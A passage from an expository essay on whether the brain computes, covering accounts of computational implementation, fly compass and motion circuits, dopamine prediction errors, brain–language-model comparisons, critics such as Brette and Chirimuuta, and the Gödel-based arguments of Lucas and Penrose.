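If Chalmers is right, an object can have several true computational descriptions, as a laptop does when it runs several programs at once. An observer can choose among them but can't make a false description true. Curtis-Trudel concedes more to Searle. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege: the same pile is fifty-two cards or one pack, depending on what we decide to count. Once we have decided, the number is not up to us, and Curtis-Trudel thinks the same is true of computation.

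Searle would say that an object whose structure perfectly matches a computation's still isn't computing until someone uses it. This seems to be partly a dispute about the word "computation". He allows that a brain might contain the same pattern as a running program, and an engineer who wanted to reproduce the pattern would need to know whether it does. He also holds that the pattern explains nothing, because only the physical parts cause anything. The slow laptop counts against this, because knowing the sorting method lets us predict how the delay will grow with longer lists, whatever the chips are made of.

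### A mechanism with a job to do

Piccinini also thinks that a match of structure is not enough, but he requires a function rather than a user. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is an organized set of parts with functions, and one of the system's functions is to turn some states into others according to a rule. The rule must depend only on the differences between the states, not on the material they are in. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, contrast this with circulation, where many kinds of pump could do the heart's work but they would all have to move blood. Fingernails don't compute because computing isn't their function, and rocks don't because they have no functions.

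The mechanistic account allows for mistakes. Suppose the relay has a worn contact and sticks on the second pulse. Given 1011, it ends with the lamp off, which wrongly indicates an even number of 1s. On a purely causal account, the relay has correctly carried out some other computation, but on the mechanistic account it has miscomputed, because its job was to tell odd from even.

Nobody designed the brain, so its function can't come from an engineer, as the relay's does. Colombo and Piccinini describe two ways to determine a biological function without an observer. The function may be what a mechanism now contributes to an organism's goals, such as survival, or what it did in the past that caused evolution or learning to preserve it. This is a fairly direct reply to Searle, who himself used the fact that hearts pump blood as an example of a plain fact. If pumping blood can be the heart's biological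 function, computing might be the brain's. But Colombo and Piccinini admit that philosophers still dispute what functions are, and whether brains have the function of computing while stomachs do not.

More recently, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson proposed a stricter kind of mapping, in which an object's physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states do. The rock fails because anyone who knows that it is in r3, rather than just in A, also knows that this is the second A of the run. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, calls the book a "clear triumph" but wonders whether it leaves any role for the mechanistic account. No account is generally accepted, although Curtis-Trudel reports that few philosophers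 now accept Putnam and Searle's radical conclusion.

### If the whole universe computes

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. In Putnam's extreme version, every system performs every computation. Chalmers accepts a mild version, since every object implements at least a trivial one-state automaton.

Some physicists and computer scientists go further and hold that the universe is itself a computer. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the physicist Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each of which updates in steps according to the states of its neighbours. Space, time and every physical quantity would then have to come in discrete units at some very small scale. That is testable in principle, but there is no direct evidence for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A later version treats the universe as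 a quantum computer, but this description may only restate quantum mechanics in new words.

In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2014) distinguishes three readings of the claim that a bouncing ball is "all computation". It could mean that computing is a useful way to describe the ball, that a computation can explain its future states, or that bouncing is nothing but computing. He argues that the last reading is absurd, because a computer model of a hurricane would then be a hurricane.

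If the universe computes, then so does the brain, but so do the skull and the liver, and a brain still computes after death. The claim that the brain computes would then be true, but it would not explain how a living brain can recognize a face when a liver cannot. Defenders of the milder versions reply that the explanation lies in which computation a system performs. That is reasonable, but someone must then specify which computation the brain performs and show that other things don't perform it.

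### What a claim about the brain has to show

An account of implementation that does not count rocks as computers has not shown that brains compute. Colombo and Piccinini say this about every account of implementation, including their own. Such an account only makes "the brain computes" a claim that evidence could support or refute.

Suppose researchers claim that the visual system computes distance from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Before they see the results, they have to specify which neural states correspond to which states of the computation. The pairing also has to hold for images the subject hasn't yet seen. If the model has separate parts, changing one of the matching parts of the brain should alter the others as the model predicts. The researchers also need some reason to think that this circuit's function is to judge distance, so that a misjudged distance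 counts as an error and not as a different computation. Finally, some systems must lack the computation. Curtis-Trudel notes that the computation is supposed to help explain why healthy people are good at grasping objects while people with certain brain injuries are not, and it can't do that if the injured brains are running it too.

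## What evidence is there that brains compute?

The best evidence comes from cases where theorists described a computation first and experimenters later found neurons that seem to carry it out. The order matters because it prevents anyone from attaching labels to whatever the neurons happened to do, as Putnam did with the rock. There are few such cases, and the clearest come from flies.

### The fly's compass

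A fly can keep track of which way it is facing in complete darkness by adding up its turns. If it starts at 0°, turns 90° to the right and then 30° back to the left, it is facing 60°. The inputs are turns, the output is a heading, and the rule is addition.

Theorists proposed a network that could do this, the ring attractor, several decades ago. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analyse a simple version. Each neuron in a ring has a preferred direction, θ, and the connection between neurons j and k has the strength

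J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)

The cosine is 1 when two neurons prefer the same direction and −1 when they prefer opposite ones. J_E sets the strength of this effect, and J_I is negative and adds the same inhibition to every pair. Neurons with similar preferences therefore excite one another and inhibit the rest, so activity gathers into a single "bump" that stays in place when there is no input. Two side rings receive signals about how fast the animal is turning, and they move the bump because their connections back to the main ring are shifted slightly to one side.

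Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman later observed such a bump in a doughnut-shaped part of the fruit fly's brain. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists the signs that it behaves like a ring attractor. The bump follows a landmark, persists after the landmark disappears, and locks on to one landmark when there are two. The ring has 16 wedges, and *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* gives the bump's measured width as about 82°. Researchers also found the side rings. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second group of neurons that carries turning signals and moves the bump in darkness, and Noorman and colleagues note that these neurons connect to the compass as the theory had proposed.

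Flies also need this bump of activity to hold a steady course in an arbitrary direction, according to *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which is based on a connectome of this region (a map of its neurons and their connections). A bump in the wrong place is therefore an error, rather than a correct answer to some other problem. This case meets most of the conditions for a claim about computation in the brain.

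The theory did get one thing wrong. Theorists expected a ring with as few neurons as the fly's to be imprecise. They thought the bump would slide towards a few favoured positions whenever the fly stopped, and would fail to register slow turns. Noorman and colleagues recorded from flies walking on an air-supported ball in the dark, and in several of them saw neither problem. They then proved that a ring of N neurons can hold the bump at any angle if J_E takes one of N − 3 exact values, so a ring of six neurons has three such settings. Small networks are still more sensitive to noise and poor tuning. Noorman and colleagues revised the theory after the fact, but their revision is fairly constrained, since it specifies exactly which settings should work.

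The compass may not be unique to insects. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* reports that larval zebrafish have cells that look very similar.

### Dopamine and reward-prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces how it came to be associated with a formula. Psychologists found that animals learn mainly when events differ from what they expected. Theorists turned this finding into mathematical rules, which helped inspire temporal difference learning, a method by which machines learn from rewards. Neuroscientists noticed only afterward that dopamine neurons behave much like the error term in that method.

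*Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the error as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward the animal gets now, V(t) is its current estimate of the reward still to come, and V(t+1) is its estimate a moment later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a monkey sees a light at unpredictable times, and each time gets a drop of juice worth 1 shortly afterwards. Let γ be 1. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the monkey raises its estimate by half of each error, the value it attaches to the light goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and so on towards 1. As this value rises, the error at the juice shrinks and an error appears at the light, because the monkey doesn't expect the light but now expects juice to follow it.

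| Event | r(t) | V(t+1) | V(t) | Error δ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| After training: light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| After training: juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After training: juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons follow this pattern quite closely, firing more for a positive error and less for a negative one. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* adds that they also respond to timing. If a reward comes late, their firing drops when it was due and rises when it arrives. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a harder test, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps with several possible rewards. The predicted error was largest in the middle of the sequence, and the neurons' responses rose and fell with it.

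The formula doesn't specify how the brain arrives at V. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons also respond to cues that had never come with a reward, if the rats could infer that one was likely. The simplest account, that a cue's value is a stored record of the rewards that have followed it, is therefore wrong. The subtraction may still be right, but some other process has to supply the numbers. Dudhabhate and Costa also acknowledge that the whole hypothesis is controversial.

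Still, this is a good example of the same rule working in two different materials, since machines use temporal difference learning without dopamine. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* points out that most practical successes of machines that learn from rewards rely on this rule.

### How a fly sees motion

A single light-sensitive cell can't detect which way something is moving, so a circuit has to compare what neighbouring cells sense at slightly different times. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) examines whether knowing only such a circuit's wiring and task is enough to work out what each neuron does.

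Researchers built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections copied from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Such a map doesn't show how quickly each type of neuron reacts or how strong a single connection is. That left 734 unknown numbers, which the researchers set by training the network to detect motion in video clips. They trained 50 versions and used no recordings from real neurons.

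Then they compared the networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly respond more to light getting brighter, others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical response across the trained networks was correct for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as the ones that respond to motion in particular directions. The training did not depend on any of these recordings, but they already existed, so the results were not predictions in the strictest sense.

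The trained networks also show how a T4 cell could detect the direction of motion. The cell gets fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from a point next to it. An edge moving in the cell's preferred direction reaches the exciting point first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way reaches the inhibiting point first, so both signals arrive together and largely cancel out. This mechanism agrees with experiments on real flies.

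Both the wiring and the task were necessary for good predictions. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted brightness preferences well and direction preferences badly. Networks with only a rough version of the wiring did poorly even after training. Even with both, training didn't always lead to the fly's solution. In some of the 50 networks, one subtype of T4 cell preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so someone choosing a network by performance alone could easily have picked one that didn't match the fly.

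The circuit has a task, which is to detect motion for the fly, and knowing this task helped the researchers work out what the individual cells do. Good predictions alone would not show that the circuit computes, just as a good weather model does not show that clouds, which have no task, compute.

*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, reports that for senses other than vision, wiring maps have more often confirmed and completed existing circuit models than led to unexpected ones.

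### Language models and human brains

The evidence so far isn't about human thought. The closest thing to evidence about that comes from comparing brain activity with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Researchers record volunteers' brain activity while they listen to a story, and give the same story to a model. At each of its layers, the model turns every word into a long list of numbers. The researchers look for a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the brain activity, then test it on a part of the story they didn't use to find it.

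*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model GPT-2 XL with brain activity in nine epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain and listened to a 30-minute podcast. In Broca's area, a region important for language, the model's early layers best matched activity near the start of each word, and its deeper layers matched later activity. For words the model had predicted correctly, the correlation between depth and timing across its 48 layers was 0.85. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same podcast to test models with between 82 million and 70 billion adjustable numbers. Larger models predicted brain activity better, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 billion.

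Goldstein and colleagues see this as evidence that brains and language models share computational principles. But the activity of two systems with the same input tends to correlate even if they process it differently. When a narrator speeds up, for example, both the listener's brain and the model must process more words per second.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, re-examined three datasets used in an influential earlier study, which had reported that GPT-2 XL predicted all of the predictable brain activity in one of them. That study had shuffled the sentences before choosing which to hold back for testing, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain activity drifts slowly, so recordings for neighbouring sentences look alike. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contained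 no language, only information about which sentences were close together, and it predicted brain activity as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they held back whole passages instead, the dummy scored zero, but a few simple features (position in the text, the rate of words, and a fixed list of numbers for each word's meaning) accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL could predict.

They stress that most studies of other datasets avoid the shuffling mistake. Hong and colleagues, for example, avoided it, and their models still matched brain activity better than fixed word meanings did. So there is probably a real match between language models and brains, though a smaller one than the early results suggested.

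It is less clear what the match consists of. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They found a match in all three languages. But the different layers of a model predicted nearly the same brain regions, and representations that took account of context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word meanings. These results count against the idea that a model's layers line up with successive regions of the brain. They don't flatly contradict Goldstein and colleagues, because the scanner took one picture every two seconds, which is too slow to detect the order of events within a single word.

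*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a stricter standard. A model had to beat scrambled versions of itself and reproduce the pattern of similarity between brain recordings, among other requirements. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. Some brain recordings passed the similarity test when Jia treated them as models, so the test can be passed. However, some comparisons had few independent recordings, so the failures are weak evidence about language models in general.

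Another approach is to choose sentences for which the theories predict different results. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) had 30 people read 108 sentences in a scanner. (James Fodor is not the Jerry Fodor who proposed the language of thought.) Some pairs used nearly the same words in different roles, such as a cameraman who brings equipment to a director and a director who brings a cameraman to the equipment. The sentences in these pairs differed more in people's brain activity than in the language models' internal representations. For these pairs, the models' correlation with brain activity was −0.045, compared with 0.070 for a method that explicitly labels who did what to whom. Both correlations are tiny, but the difference between them was statistically robust and gives some support to the symbolic side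 of the old dispute about symbols and networks.

When the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 to rate how similar the same sentences were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, even though language models' internal representations of the sentences do not resemble the brain's.

One system's states can also predict another's without the two sharing a procedure. For example, the running count in the machine that counts 1s perfectly predicts the position of the relay in the machine that only flips.

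*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on tests of grammar and meaning. This suggests that whatever language models share with brains is useful for language, but they may share information about language rather than a way of processing it.

### Are codes and programs the wrong ideas?

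Some critics think that all this research starts from the wrong concepts. In *The brain, in theory*, a summary of his 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that code, computation, control and optimization are concepts from engineering, and that nobody engineered the brain. It develops rather than being assembled, and its parts are living cells. He thinks theorists who treat biology as "just implementation" have assumed what they needed to show.

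In a 2019 article, Brette argues more specifically against the idea that neurons encode properties of a stimulus. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal lines at various angles, all equally bright, and finds that a neuron fires 20 times a second when the line is at 30°. The same neuron might also fire 20 times a second for a fainter line at another angle, so the experimenter can infer the angle from the firing rate only because the brightness was fixed. Outside the experiment brightness varies, so the rest of the brain can't infer the angle from that rate alone. Brette adds that a firing rate is a count of events over a period the observer chooses, not a state of the brain.

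This is a good objection to many claims that some neuron "codes for" something. It has less force against the fly's compass, because other neurons in the fly depend on the position of the bump, and the bump keeps tracking the heading whether the fly can see landmarks or is walking in the dark. A computationalist can accept that a correlation seen by an experimenter is not enough, and require that the rest of the brain uses the signal. Many published "codes" would not meet that requirement until someone shows that the brain uses them.

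Brette also denies that the brain is programmable. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he points out that McCulloch and Pitts's networks can carry out any logical function only if someone sets the connections appropriately. A pile of transistors could do the same if someone wired it up, but that doesn't make the pile a computer. A modeller sets the strengths of a model's connections from outside, whereas in a brain they keep changing as part of the process.

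This objection is easier to answer, because the computational theory of mind does not need a programmable brain. Brette himself says this is why people usually debate whether the brain computes, rather than whether it is a computer. If the brain's connections change according to a rule, that rule can be part of the computation. Temporal difference learning, for example, is a rule for changing the estimates that it uses.

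Nobody engineered the heart, but people understood it better once they had pumps to compare it with. Whether a computer is as good a comparison for the brain depends on how well the resulting explanations work. They work well for the compass, but it is too early to say for most of the human brain.

### A simplification mistaken for the brain

In Brain Inspired's *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta*, an interview about her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta says that neuroscientists' models of perception are computational largely because computation is a convenient way to simplify. She doesn't object to computational models, but it doesn't follow that neuroscientists have discovered "an inherently computational system" in the brain. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she concludes that no model can represent a neural system in its full complexity.

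The details left out of the simplified picture of the brain could matter. New Books Network's *M. Chirimuuta, "The Brain Abstracted"* mentions one reason to suspect they do: brains use very little energy, while the AI systems built on that picture need enormous data centres.

Her warning applies to the fly research too. Lappalainen and colleagues treated almost every neuron as a single compartment and left out the electrical connections between neurons and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. They simplified partly to make the problem manageable.

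One reply is that every science simplifies, and a simplified model can still be right about something. *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* gives the example of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how a nerve impulse arises. The model leaves out most of what happens in a neuron but still captures part of it. On this view, the important question is which omitted features matter, and for what.

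A computationalist can also argue that if the brain's job in some case is to compute, a description that ignores the material leaves out nothing that matters to that job. This can't be assumed, but researchers can sometimes test it by removing details from a model and checking whether its predictions get worse. When Lappalainen and colleagues treated the four subtypes of T4 cell as one type, the predictions were just as good. When they merged all the excitatory types into one and did much the same for the inhibitory ones, the predictions became about as poor as those of a network with random settings. These results partly show which details matter for this circuit.

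Chirimuuta's argument is stronger for the human brain. Nobody can run that test on the circuits behind a conversation, because nobody has mapped their wiring or precisely described their task. For now, the claim that the omitted details don't matter to human intelligence is a guess. The energy comparison is weaker evidence for her view, because it shows that brains are efficient machines, and they could still be computers.

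### Chemistry, hormones and emotion

Another objection is that computers have nothing like the brain's chemistry, moods or emotions. Hormones change how a person thinks, moods affect memory and judgement, and Olkowski argues that emotion may be more basic than calculation.

The brain's use of chemicals is compatible with computing, because a chemical can carry a quantity as well as a voltage can. If a hormone doubles the response of a group of neurons, a model can represent this by doubling a number that all of them share. Dopamine, a chemical closely tied to motivation, is the subject of one of the most successful computational theories in neuroscience.

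Some versions of the objection apply only to digital computers, so they fail if the brain is partly analog. The fly's heading varies continuously, and many neurons in its early visual system send graded signals instead of all-or-none spikes. Piccinini thinks neural computation is its own kind, neither purely digital nor purely analog. A digital machine could still approximate it if the last digits don't matter, as in Turing's example of the differential analyser.

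Computationalists shouldn't count every chemical effect as computation, because then the claim that brains compute would no longer distinguish them from livers. Sugar in the blood keeps neurons alive, but a model of the brain's computation can leave it out, just as a description of a program leaves out the computer's power supply. For hormones and emotions, researchers have to show case by case that a chemical matters because of the signal it carries, and not because of its other properties. They have done this to some extent for dopamine and reward, but not for grief or curiosity. Whether feelings need a particular chemistry is also a separate question from whether intelligence does.

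### How much of human intelligence do these cases cover?

These examples cover very little of human intelligence. The compass tracks one angle, and the dopamine signal is, to a first approximation, one number. The motion network performs only one of the many tasks of a fly's visual system. Humans share some of this machinery, or something like it, but it isn't what people mean when they ask whether machines can replicate human intelligence.

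Language is closer to human intelligence, but the evidence here is much weaker. Comparisons between brains and language models show that both contain some of the same information, but not yet that they process it in the same way. Even a complete theory of the brain's language regions would leave out much of human thinking. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes work by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who found that these regions are not active when people work with numbers or think about what someone else believes.

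The successful cases also skew toward problems that are easy to define. Theorists could propose circuits in advance for computing heading and the direction of a moving edge because both are easy to define. Nobody has an equally precise definition of what a person does when they see the point of an argument or think of a new experiment. These abilities may be just as computational but harder to study, or the approach may work only for problems that are easy to define.

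The first explanation seems more likely. Human brains are made of the same general kind of cells as the circuits that seem to compute, and computational explanations have kept working as the tools for recording and mapping neurons improved. This is a decent reason to expect more successes, and it makes it more plausible that human intelligence is a computation.

But nobody yet has a correct computational account of human intelligence, or even of a single central ability such as reasoning. In Marr's terms, researchers can describe the task in a few cases and have partial evidence about the machinery, but they don't know the brain's algorithms for thinking. The evidence therefore supports the first premise of the argument for machine intelligence, but it doesn't give engineers a program to copy.

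## Could the brain do something that no computer can?

The argument for machine intelligence assumes that a universal machine can run whatever computation the brain performs. That assumption would fail if brains did something that no Turing machine can do. Such tasks exist, at least in mathematics, and the best known is the halting problem.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

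Suppose someone had written a program, H, that solves the problem. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does two things:

1. D runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.

Now we give D its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if H's answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no program can solve the halting problem. A problem is uncomputable when no Turing machine gives the right answer in every case.

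People can still answer many individual cases. One example comes from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version, which treats each whole number x above 1 as having an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error in the predicted count up to any number n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

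A program could check each n in turn and stop if it found an error above a certain exact limit. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if this program never stops. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system proved that it never does. This settles one case of the halting problem but doesn't provide a method for all of them.

### Can a computer simulate any physical object?

Some tasks, such as solving the halting problem, are impossible for every Turing machine, but this doesn't show that any physical object can do them. The physical Church–Turing principle implies that none can, because a universal machine could simulate any physical object. Deutsch's version of the principle, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), requires the simulation to be perfect, meaning that no experiment could distinguish its outputs from the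 object's, even statistically. It also requires the universal machine to work by "finite means", so the machine can't, for example, do infinitely much in a single step.

A short argument about brains follows:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal machine can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So a universal machine can simulate a brain.

This argument doesn't assume that brains compute, and it would work equally well for livers or thunderstorms. But it depends heavily on the second premise, which is a conjecture about physics. Deutsch says that logic alone doesn't forbid a device that solves the halting problem, known as a hypercomputer, and he describes how people could come to believe in one. A physical theory might imply that a certain device can tell, within a fixed time, whether any given program stops. People could test this by running many programs on ordinary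 computers, and they would refute the theory if a program stopped after the device had indicated that it wouldn't. If the theory passed this test and many others, physicists would have good reason to give up the principle.

Nobody has built or found a hypercomputer. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, Elwes points out that cellular automata, neural networks, logic circuits and even quantum computers can compute only what a Turing machine can. Quantum computers are faster at some tasks, but Deutsch showed that they compute the same functions of whole numbers as Turing machines. This is fairly weak evidence about brains, though, because people invented all these systems.

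The laws of physics provide better evidence. In a comment on Elwes's post, the mathematical physicist John Baez mentions a result from his undergraduate thesis. A Turing machine can approximate what Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, predicts for charged point particles. Brains are largely made of electrons and atomic nuclei, which are charged, so it would be surprising if the brain's chemistry were uncomputable.

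The evidence still has gaps. The general rules of quantum theory would allow some uncomputable processes, though none of the known forces produces one, and physicists don't yet have an accepted quantum theory of gravity. If the brain's quantities vary continuously, the argument shows only that a computer could approximate them well. The principle also doesn't limit how much computation a simulation might need, and Baez adds that nobody is anywhere near being able to simulate a brain particle by particle.

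Elwes thinks that if the mind is not computable, it must have some extra metaphysical ingredient, be a hypercomputer, or depend essentially on randomness. He considers all three less likely than a computable mind, and the hypercomputer least likely. Randomness would give brains little advantage over computers, because engineers can attach a physical source of random digits to a machine.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

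The best-known attempt to prove that minds can do more than machines relies on logic instead of physics. It uses a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to list everything that follows from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel showed how to take any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic and construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not provable in S". He showed that if S proved this sentence, S would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, the sentence is not provable in S, and is therefore true.

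The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this against the idea that the mind is a machine. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a human mind.
2. The arithmetical statements the machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce the Gödel sentence of S.
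4. A human being can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the machine is not a complete model of that human being's mind.

We could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have its own Gödel sentence. Even if we added a rule that generates an infinite list of Gödel sentences, the machine with that rule would have a Gödel sentence that isn't on the list.

### Can people really see that the sentence is true?

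Most critics reject step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if S is consistent*. A machine can prove this conditional too, and computers have checked proofs of Gödel's theorem since the 1980s. To go further than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. If S is a complete model of that person's own mathematical reasoning, they have to know that their reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

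According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before the paper came out. Gödel's second theorem makes the problem worse, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove their own consistency either.

Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove every statement. People don't believe just anything, and they correct contradictions when they notice them.

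This reply overlooks that a contradiction can stay hidden. Aaronson mentions that Lean, a programming language used to check mathematical proofs by computer, once had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1. People still used Lean successfully. Human reasoning might also contain a contradiction that nobody has found. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but that wouldn't show that we are consistent.

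In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem with step 4. We have to know a system's exact axioms and rules to construct its Gödel sentence. If the human mind is a formal system, it may be so complicated that no human could write it down, let alone find its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other people and computers could help. They might, but step 4 requires that they succeed for every machine that could be a model of the mind.

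C. H. Whiteley made fun of the argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes from this that their minds are fundamentally different from his.

### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion from his own theorem in a 1951 lecture. Koellner (2018) reconstructs that conclusion in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

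Let K be everything that an idealized human mathematician could ever prove, and assume that K contains only truths. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements in K. Because these are all true, the machine's formal system is consistent, so there is some arithmetical truth that it can't prove. That truth is therefore not in K, and neither is its negation, which is false. So there is a question in arithmetic that no human could ever settle by proof.

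So either no machine can match the idealized human mathematician, or there are arithmetical questions that people can never settle. Both could be true. Gödel himself believed that the mind is not a machine and that there are no such questions, but didn't think he could prove either. He accepted that a machine might be equivalent to the human mind in mathematics, as long as people could never be mathematically certain that everything it produced was correct. The mind would then be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

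Koellner turns these ideas into a formal theory with explicit assumptions about truth and provability. Gödel's either-or is a theorem of this theory. But results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the theory's assumptions are not enough to prove that the mind isn't a machine. Koellner concludes that Lucas's argument rests on an oversight that Gödel avoided. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is not mechanical.

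The idealized mathematician in this debate is also very unlike a real one. Koellner lets this mathematician know every truth of basic logic, most of which contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. A real person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and a machine could in principle produce the same list. Lucas objected that what counts is what a living person *could* still do. But if the goal is to build a machine that matches real people, it hardly matters whether the machine would also match someone with unlimited time and memory.

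### Penrose's new argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose tried to get round some of these problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a summary based on one by Chalmers. With an imaginary mathematician called Ann, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of Ann's reasoning, and that she makes this assumption herself.
2. Ann knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. On her assumption, she can therefore conclude that F is sound. She can also conclude that F′ is sound, where F′ is F plus the statement that F captures her reasoning.
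3. So she knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. On the assumption, Ann's reasoning is the same as that of F′. So she both can and cannot establish the sentence, which is a contradiction.
6. So no formal system captures Ann's reasoning.

Chalmers thinks step 2 is the weakest, because Ann can't simply know that her reasoning is sound. He argues that her claim to know this leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction in step 5 doesn't show that the original assumption was wrong, because it could come from Ann's confidence in her own soundness.

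The history of mathematics also gives Ann reasons for doubt. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. If mathematicians can be wrong about which proofs are correct, they could presumably also be wrong about which truths are unassailable.

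Koellner (2018) writes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that Penrose's argument also requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Notions of this kind produce paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", so we can't rely on our ordinary intuitions about them.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't be enough, since a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, although very slowly. So he proposed new physics. In standard quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of several states, and measuring it produces one of them at random. Penrose thinks gravity makes the combination break down without a measurement. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, the outcome in his theory depends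 on a "non-computable" influence built into the structure of space and time, and is neither random nor the result of an algorithm.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. The main physical objection is that the warm, wet environment of the brain should destroy any delicate quantum state almost immediately. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such a state in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, which is ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions in 2002 and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. This is still too short, but they suggested ways in which cells might protect the states for longer.

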